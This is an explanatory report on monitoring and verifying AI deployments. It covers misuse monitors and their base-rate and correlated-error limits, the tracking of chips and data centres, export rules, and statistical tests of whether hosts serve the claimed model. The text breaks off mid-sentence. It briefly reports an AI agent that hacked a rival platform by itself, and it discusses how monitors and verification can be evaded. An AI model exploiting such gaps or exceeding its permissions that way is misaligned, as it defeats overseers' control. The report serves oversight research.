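# Monitoring and Verification of Dangerous or Manipulative AI Deployments

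## What must be checked, and why detection is hard

Monitoring and verification of AI deployments means finding out what AI systems do once they are in use and checking the claims of the companies behind them. Deployment means putting an AI model to use in any setting, whether as a public chatbot, as a service for selected customers, or as a tool that only the developer's own staff can reach (internal deployment). A regulator may want to know whether a system helps people plan attacks or deceives its customers. A rival state may want to know whether an agreed limit holds. Both are hard to establish because the party being checked holds most of the evidence. The field is still young and borrows much from financial auditing and nuclear arms control.

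### The deployment chain

Several parties usually handle an AI model before it affects anyone. The developer trains it, producing the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone with a copy run it. The host runs it on computers, typically in a cloud data centre. The operator builds a service on it, writes its standing instructions (the system prompt) and connects it to data and tools. The user talks to it or gives it tasks. The affected person, such as a job applicant whom a hiring tool ranked low, may never have interacted with the system. One company can fill several of these roles, and in internal deployment the developer fills almost all of them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computers can host it.

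Legal texts divide the chain differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assigns roles using the definitions in the EU's AI Act. A "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. Under this reading, a platform that runs a ranking system on its members is a deployer, but a lone person who makes a revenge deepfake is not, because the use is personal.

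Knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limits and the failures already found, but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model to a particular job are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they make the choices closest to the harm. Users understand their own use best but may never hear of a failure found upstream. Commercial secrecy explains part of this, but some risks arise only when components from different firms interact, so no single firm could have reported them.

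*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client company adds guardrails and its own product information, often without knowing how the model works internally. Several of these organisations may also add instructions, and each sees only its own. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that if the chatbot starts to treat one group of customers worse, the client company cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another organisation's prompt or the combination.

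Records of what people typed may also be kept only briefly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the developers of those models have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. AWS's *Data retention* page gives the terms for particular models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not pass the content to Anthropic. Some customers can obtain an exemption. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no prompts or answers, whatever setting the customer chooses. Two months after an incident involving one of these models, an investigator would have to rely on the operator's own copy, if it kept one.

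### Dangerous use and manipulative use

Dangerous use includes people getting AI help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It also includes an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) going beyond what anyone permitted. For example, Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. Manipulative use influences people's beliefs or choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, often for a goal they do not see.

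*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks an auditor should examine into intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and emergent social phenomena such as addiction to AI. Manipulation does not fit neatly into any one of these. An operator who instructs a chatbot to mislead people is misusing it, but a chatbot whose training happened to reward flattery can produce much the same conversations without anyone intending it.

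Detecting dangerous help and detecting manipulation require different evidence. An expert can often recognise dangerous help from the record alone, because the record contains a working recipe, a piece of attack code or a command that the agent had no permission to run. Manipulation depends on facts outside the text. For example, "Only two left in stock" is useful information if it is true but a pressure tactic if the warehouse holds two thousand, and the conversation is identical in both cases. One system can also cause both harms, as when an agent writes deceptive emails to obtain passwords.

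### Monitoring, audit and verification

Monitoring is continuous observation of a system in use for signs of harm. The developer or host usually does it because they handle the traffic, so outsiders have to take their word for what they found. An audit is a bounded examination by an outside party that ends in a stated conclusion. Audits make outsiders less dependent on the developer or host, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to expire when those conditions no longer apply, with automated monitoring between the deep examinations.

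Verification means checking a party's claim, or its compliance with a rule, against evidence that does not depend on that party's word. It provides a degree of confidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Nuclear inspection is the usual model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a state's reports with the agency's inspection findings and with other information, including open sources and what states volunteer about each other. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, says the system works because of this cross-checking. Monitoring, auditing and verification overlap in practice, since monitoring records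 can serve as evidence in an audit, and an audit can verify claims.

### Four questions

Suppose a company or a state (the prover) reports all its large-scale AI computing to a regulator or another state (the verifier). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide what the verifier must then establish into four questions:

- Did the declared models and outputs come about as the prover claims?
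- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires?
- Do the declarations account for all large-scale use of the known data centres?
- Does the prover have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of AI chips?

A prover can be honest and still fail on required properties. For example, it might openly declare a deployment that lacks a necessary approval and hope that nobody notices. But if all four answers are satisfactory, there can be no large violation, because all the computing work is declared and compliant.

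The division also shows where a scheme is weak. A prover who wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so a scheme's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the lowest of its chances on the four questions. If a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation on three of the questions and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the overall chance is about 20%. Baker and colleagues note that this estimate ignores small violations spread over several questions. Technical proposals often address only one question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, uses the framework to look for undeclared work in a computing cluster but does not address whether the declared work is compliant.

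Testing only the products that a company sells would be simpler, but it would miss deployments that are not public, which could include disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe internal research. A dishonest company might also recognise the tester and serve a better-behaved model. When a model fails a test, the tester learns how it behaves but not why, and so can't tell whether its safeguards were always too weak or someone trained them away.

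Baker and colleagues designed the framework for computing work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and they concede that a deployment may not need that scale to be dangerous. A single conversation in which a model helps a poisoner is far below that threshold, so finding it is a job for monitoring.

They add a warning that applies to all four questions. A verifier may prove that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, or that the model scores below some level on a risk test, and still not know whether the rule prevents the harm it was meant to prevent. Finding that out requires separate analysis. Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious about tests of models. They write that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, and that verifiers may be unable to check many important properties even with perfect security and full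 proof of which model was tested.

### From a ban to a checkable claim

The rule "Nobody may deploy AI that helps people make biological weapons" has a clear aim but is hard for an inspector to apply. It doesn't specify which system to test, how much help counts, what to compare that help with, or how long the result remains valid. Baker and colleagues make such rules checkable by restating them as measurable properties of models, data and code. Their version of a weapons rule requires that, before large-scale deployment, a new model be tested for how much it increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and tested again after any fix. Similarly, they restate a duty to reduce risk as a duty to filter certain inputs or run checks on outputs.

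The same can be done for manipulation, though it is harder. EU law already prohibits some forms of manipulation. The two claims below are invented examples, each with a specified system, period, measurement and limit.

| | Dangerous capability | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | From January to June, the host served model M to the public only with filter F switched on, and M with F raised novices' scores on a fixed set of weapons-related questions by at most 5 percentage points over web search. | From January to June, a retailer's shopping assistant made no false statement about price or stock, and its customers bought the retailer's own brand at most 2 points more often than customers with an assistant that had no sales instructions. |
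| Would support it | Outside testers' results; proof that the tested weights and filter match those in service; a complete record of the filter's status | The full system prompt; conversations that agree with stock and price records; a trial that assigns customers to the two assistants at random |
| Would refute it | A larger gain in a sound repeat test; an unfiltered period; a different model in service | An instruction to invent shortages; one false statement about stock; a larger difference in purchases |
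| Who holds the evidence | Developer: weights and its own test results. Host: serving records and perhaps conversations. Outside testers: their scores | Retailer: prompt, stock records and purchases. Host: perhaps recent conversations. Customers: what they believed and why they bought |

Refuting either claim is easier than confirming it. One unfiltered week in the host's records would refute the weapons claim, whereas a good test score supports it only to the extent that the test questions resemble what a real attacker would ask. The manipulation claim is also harder to test because the difference in purchases is only a proxy for manipulation. Customers might buy more of the retailer's own brand because the assistant truthfully told them it was cheaper, and an assistant might pressure people relentlessly without changing what they buy. Baker and colleagues' warning about technical rules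 applies fully to this measure.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. This rate is an assumption. Real rates depend on the type of harm and how strictly it is defined, and the rate for manipulation could be much higher. An inspector who read 10,000 conversations at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones, and would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

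Automated detectors can read every conversation, but when harmful conversations are rare, even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a day's 10 million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 99,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take about 5,000 hours to review, or more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

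In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the detector's catch rate and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags), the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*, and raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors that must predict misbehaviour, tries to correct for it by scoring them as if 8% of cases were bad. That figure is a rough proxy based on the rate of malicious user requests.

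A monitor's published scores can therefore be much better than its results in deployment. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents, the best monitor caught 95.4% of rogue cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. 60% of its alerts were right, but 8.1% of the test cases were rogue. If only one case in 100,000 were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 5,900 would be right. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids measures that shift with the share of bad cases and instead reports the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, capped at 10%. That cap is reasonable for comparing monitors, but on 10 million conversations a day it would allow a million false alarms.

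How much a false alarm matters depends on the response it triggers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes hard responses, such as blocking an answer, from soft ones, such as having a model rewrite it. A service might tolerate 100,000 false alarms a day if each only triggers a rewrite, but no regulator could investigate that many.

The natural remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second check also catches 99% of the harmful conversations that reach it and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the two checks make their errors independently, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so a reviewer is right to take each alarm seriously. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general rule that the likelihood ratios of independent checks multiply, where a check's likelihood ratio is its catch rate divided by its false-positive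 rate. Here the ratios are 99 for the first check and 990 for the second, and their product, about 98,000, raises odds of 1 to 99,999 to roughly even.

Independence means that a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be wrongly flagged by the second. This is doubtful because the first detector's false alarms are unusual conversations, many of them with nurses asking about overdoses or students of computer security, and these could easily trigger the second detector too. A false-positive rate of 0.1% over all traffic still allows 10,000 mistakes a day, and in the worst case all of them are conversations the first check had already flagged.

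| Checks in use | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Both, independent errors | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| Both, errors overlap as far as possible | 98 | 10,000 | about 1% |

Measurements suggest that AI checks share many errors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that decide whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead. Two AI judges (language models that read the action and give a verdict) each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2%. Independent false alarms would multiply in the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten AI judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent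 ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Neither of the last two studies was about detecting misuse, so their exact figures may not carry over.

*Agentic Security* recommends a second check that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another company, another type of evidence or a fixed rule. The case for another company's model looks weak, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Yang's results support a different kind of check. Fixed rules that matched patterns in the text missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than the AI judge used alongside them, but together the two missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. However, Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted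 to the rules, and the rules alone missed 52.9% on a set of cases from outside their usual domain.

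## Finding where AI systems are running

None of these checks helps with an undeclared deployment, because the verifier has no conversations to read. To find one, the verifier has to look for the building, electricity and AI chips its host needs, or for a company willing to rent them out.

### Buildings, heat and electricity

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests this could be enough to identify specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. AI chips also give off a lot of heat, so infrared images could expose a large facility even if its owner has disguised the building. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan its inspections.

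Electricity use is another clue. A state could get grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. Analysts can estimate roughly how much computing a data centre does from the energy that reaches it. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

Scher and Thiergart calculated in 2024 that a data centre with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The other rows below apply the same ratio.

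| Hardware | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | about 10 kW | 9 |
| 5,000 H100s | 6 MW | 5,500 |
| 100,000 H100s | 120 MW | 110,000 |

A site with 100,000 chips would probably stand out. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide one with 5,000, since about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 MW. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. At that rate, work that needed 6 MW in 2024 would need about 2.3 MW in 2026.

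A harmful deployment can be small. A single eight-chip server can run many open-weight models, and a laptop can run the smallest. Satellites and power meters might help find a secret service with millions of users, or a site running many thousands of AI agents, but not the few servers behind a disinformation campaign.

Even large sites can escape notice if they are underground, or if their heat or power use blends into that of something bigger nearby. Combining thermal images with electricity data is of limited help because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site too small to show up in one is likely to be too small to show up in the other. Monitors must also distinguish AI data centres from others. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that over 80% of data centres' electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. Working out what a known site is computing is a separate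 accounting problem.

Trade and financial records can reveal that a country has more chips than it admits to, but not necessarily which building they are in. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in a region's chip imports that its declared data centres can't explain, and having banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. These records miss chips made inside the country, and someone who buys through shell companies may leave little financial trace.

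Records are more useful in combination. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppose a company reports importing 10,000 H100s but uses only enough power for 5,000. An inspector would know to ask whether the other 5,000 are sitting idle or have left the country.

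### Tracking chips instead of searching for data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should concentrate on tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, mainly because small sites can work together. If a treaty banned training runs that need 100,000 chips, a state could try to spread the work over twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, which would be too small for inspectors to detect reliably.

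They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an AI agreement would regulate. A duty to declare every data centre above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips and some of them running classified government networks. Inspectors would only look for AI chips anyway. Chips are also easier to track from manufacture, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the advanced ones.

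The argument is mostly about training, but it applies even more strongly to deployment. Sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging data over good connections, while copies of a finished model can serve different users without being connected to each other.

The simplest form of tracking needs no new technology. Inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The state must consent to this, and it could still hold uncounted chips that it bought before the counting began, produced secretly or smuggled in. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to watch data-centre construction as well, although they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

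The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for 90 sites of the size that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide.

Tavenner does not say who made the estimate, but her interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains what such figures are based on. US indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. The research group Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS have built statistical models from those cases to estimate the total, but nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. If it is half, the true total is twice the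 known amount, and if it is 90%, the total is ten times the known amount. The figure of 450,000 could therefore be badly wrong, though even a tenth of it would fill nine of those hidden sites.

The chip trade is hard to police because chips change hands many times. Feldgoise says a chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and it could be diverted at any of these sales. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But this covers only shipments that officials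 already have some reason to suspect.

### How a chip can prove its location

Location verification is meant to find out where chips are after their sale, without anyone having to visit them. The most promising version measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's digital signature, but only the secret key can produce it.
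2. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.
5. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance, then repeats the measurement from servers in other places.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The distance follows from the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 km per millisecond (ms), or two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If *v* is that speed and *t* is the time for the round trip, the chip can be no further away than

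$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

A reply after 10 ms means the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Radio and satellite signals travel at about 300 km per ms, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km if part of the route could use them.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a 10 ms reply rules out mainland China even with the cautious figure. A 30 ms reply would rule out very little, because the chip might be in China or near the server on a congested network. Delays in cables and equipment can only make a chip look further away than it is. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. The method works less well near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in little more than a millisecond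 to prove it was not in China.

This method assumes that the secret key never leaves the chip. The timing shows how far away the key is, and the verifier infers that the chip is in the same place. Scher and Thiergart say protecting the key is the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on the method to check each other.

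The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is more optimistic in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It rates reply timing as much harder to fake than GPS and, though less precise, precise enough to enforce export controls. IAPS also considers a software-only version feasible soon and fairly cheap, and recommends combining it with a central register of chips. The two assessments are compatible because IAPS is mainly concerned with smugglers, while Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with the resources of a state, which may be able to defeat protections that would stop a smuggler.

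CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared reply timing with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, GPS, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. The study required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and reply timing met all four requirements. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

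The researchers then compared the cost of the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply timing. This strongly supports reply timing in the comparison, but it doesn't establish how many smuggled chips either method would find in practice. Feldgoise told Tavenner that reply timing has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He expects it mainly to produce leads, which physical inspections would follow up, and to make smuggling more expensive.

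The only lead may be that a chip has stopped replying. The chip might be in a smuggler's warehouse, but it might also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall, so the value of the system depends on whether anyone has time to investigate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, as extremely constrained.

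Congress has been considering whether to require location checks. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, and these might include periodic location checks through servers. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

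Nvidia has introduced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies the identity and location of its chips. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips, and a customer planning to resell chips illegally is unlikely to use the tool voluntarily. Nvidia says it will require the tool at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that it can confirm what chips they have, and where, during BIS inspections. It also plans to visit customers after delivery. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties would apply.

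### Checking who rents the chips

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The cloud provider can more easily tell the two apart because it signs the contract, sends the bills and knows how much capacity the customer uses. Governments therefore want providers to follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks, which require them to establish who a customer is and who owns it.

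These checks could in principle find a customer that rents a single server, which no satellite could. They miss any host that owns its chips, and their reliability depends on the provider's honesty and the accuracy of the customer's paperwork.

Renting became important because it offered a way around the export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The US government first responded by attaching conditions to particular sales. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed certain chip exports to China only if the recipient checked its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

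In November 2026 the government went much further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing they will go to such a data centre needs a licence, and BIS decides each application individually. If a data centre starts to serve these companies only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, so the rule is relevant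 to deployment.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined peak speed. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At 1.2 kW per chip, they would use about 0.9 MW, less than a sixth as much as the 5,000-chip site that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide. Satellites and power data would therefore do little to help enforce the rule near its threshold. Enforcement will depend on what data centres know about their customers and whether they report it truthfully.

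The BIS rule puts pressure on data centres through their suppliers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping. Under the stricter reading in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. Intermediaries make these checks harder. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that providers may have to obtain information about their customers' customers that existing contracts may not entitle them to.

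The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so it is binding while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served the companies concerned at a significant scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or face future export restrictions.

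Its legal basis is less settled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to do so. It now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited such services for Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about past arrangements contestable.

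### Traces of chips in published weights

A newer idea is to look for evidence of the hardware in the model itself. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, the American researcher Will Depue claimed on 12 November 2026 that a model's published weights can reveal the type of chip its developer initialised it on.

Before training, software sets a model's weights to pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come from a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat with the same starting value. Their arrangement also depends on the type of chip, because different types divide the work among different numbers of computing blocks. Training changes the weights, but Depue says part of the original pattern can survive. He searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and hardware configurations for patterns that matched published models.

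He exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of the initial weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, on an Nvidia B300 chip. The same test on an older H100 did not match. He also reproduced initial values of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a rented GB200. The B300 and GB200 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose export to China the United States tightly restricts. He found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had patterns from the previous generation, Hopper.

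The exact match is the most persuasive evidence, because a search through six trillion combinations might match a few numbers by chance, but not 445 complete rows. Depue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the 24 are typical of other models, a perfect score is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about 12%.

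Even a correct match would not prove smuggling. It identifies the type of chip that generated the initial weights but not the chip's location, and a Chinese company might have rented it abroad. The developer may also have done the rest of the training on other hardware. The match does not help to locate a deployment either, since an open-weight model can run on computers its developer does not know about. Depue ran all the tests that Fakti describes, and Fakti treats independent reproduction as a condition for wider use of the method.

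## Checking which model is being served

A verifier who has found a host and its chips still does not know which model they run. An approval covers particular weights, so it means little if the host serves something else. Even a small change to the weights can alter a model's behaviour. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained two open-weight models further on 500 examples of harmful answers and could measure a change in behaviour after one pass through the examples. A host could do the same and keep the model's name, and its customers would see no difference in the list of models or on their bills.

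Most hosts that swap models probably do so for more ordinary reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a smaller or compressed model is cheaper to run, and that a host under heavy load may send requests to whichever version has room. Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault stopped the model from choosing its most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites a comparison of companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which the model's use of software tools on some hosts was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version.

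### Tests that need only the answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so a tester has to look for patterns across many answers.

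Simple checks work badly. When Cai and colleagues asked several models what they were, the models usually named their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or compression, and a hidden instruction could make a model claim to be another company's. Test scores were little better at telling models apart. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and a version with its weights compressed to 8 bits each scored 77.8%.

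Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test compares the service with a reference model, a trusted copy of the model that the host claims to serve. The tester sends the service 100 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each. The reference model answers every prompt 100 times. Each answer gets a score based on how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words tend to lie. The tester then works out where the service's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt:

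$$r = \frac{a + U\,b}{m}$$

Here *m* is the number of reference answers, *a* is how many of them have a lower score, *b* is how many tie, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the ties. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test raises an alarm if they bunch up more than chance would explain, using a threshold that allows a 5% false-positive rate.

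Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that substituted anywhere from none to all of their answers, then averaged the test's chance of detection over that range. The average was 86–90% for models with a hidden "jailbreak" prompt, an instruction meant to switch off their safeguards. It was 39–64% for models compressed to 4 bits per weight and 5–13% for 8-bit compression. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would average 5% even if it couldn't tell the models apart.

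The researchers also tried the test on live services. Llama 3.2 3B at two commercial hosts, Nebius and Novita, differed clearly from their own copy. This doesn't prove that the hosts served a different model, because they might have used different settings or software. For example, an older test that compares text letter by letter flagged the Mistral model at Hugging Face every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer.

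Honest variation is the main problem for Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a study published in October 2026. Hosts choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. These choices shift all the answers together, whereas a host that substitutes one answer in ten produces a few odd ones among many normal ones. API-TAIL looks for the odd ones. It scores each answer by how surprising the claimed model finds it:

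$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token *t*, *s* is the surprise, which is higher for less probable tokens, *H* is the average surprise the claimed model would produce at that point, and *σ*² is the variance around that average. The tester chooses the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall, which offsets much of the effect of the host's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the tester runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations and takes the highest count that any of them would normally produce.

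The false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. Detection depended heavily on which model was substituted. The table gives the chance of an alarm when 10% of answers supposedly from Qwen3.8-27B came from another model and the tester made 200 requests. Mei and colleagues built these cases by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers from their own copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

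| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative of a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the sample to 400 requests raised the outside host's figures to 62% and 93%, but the figure that had been zero did not change. Previous releases matter to a regulator, since a new approval might have been needed because the old version was unsafe.

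Mei and colleagues also ran the rank-based test on short answers, with its threshold adjusted for the same range of honest settings. With 200 requests, it never detected the main substitutes when they answered 10% of them. Mei and colleagues adapted the test themselves and were promoting a rival method, but the result is plausible. Zhu and colleagues had given both models identical settings, whereas an outsider testing a commercial service seldom knows its settings.

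### How many answers to check

Suppose a host answers a share *p* of requests with a substitute, at random. The chance that a checked answer is genuine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of *n* checked answers are genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The sample therefore includes at least one substituted answer with probability

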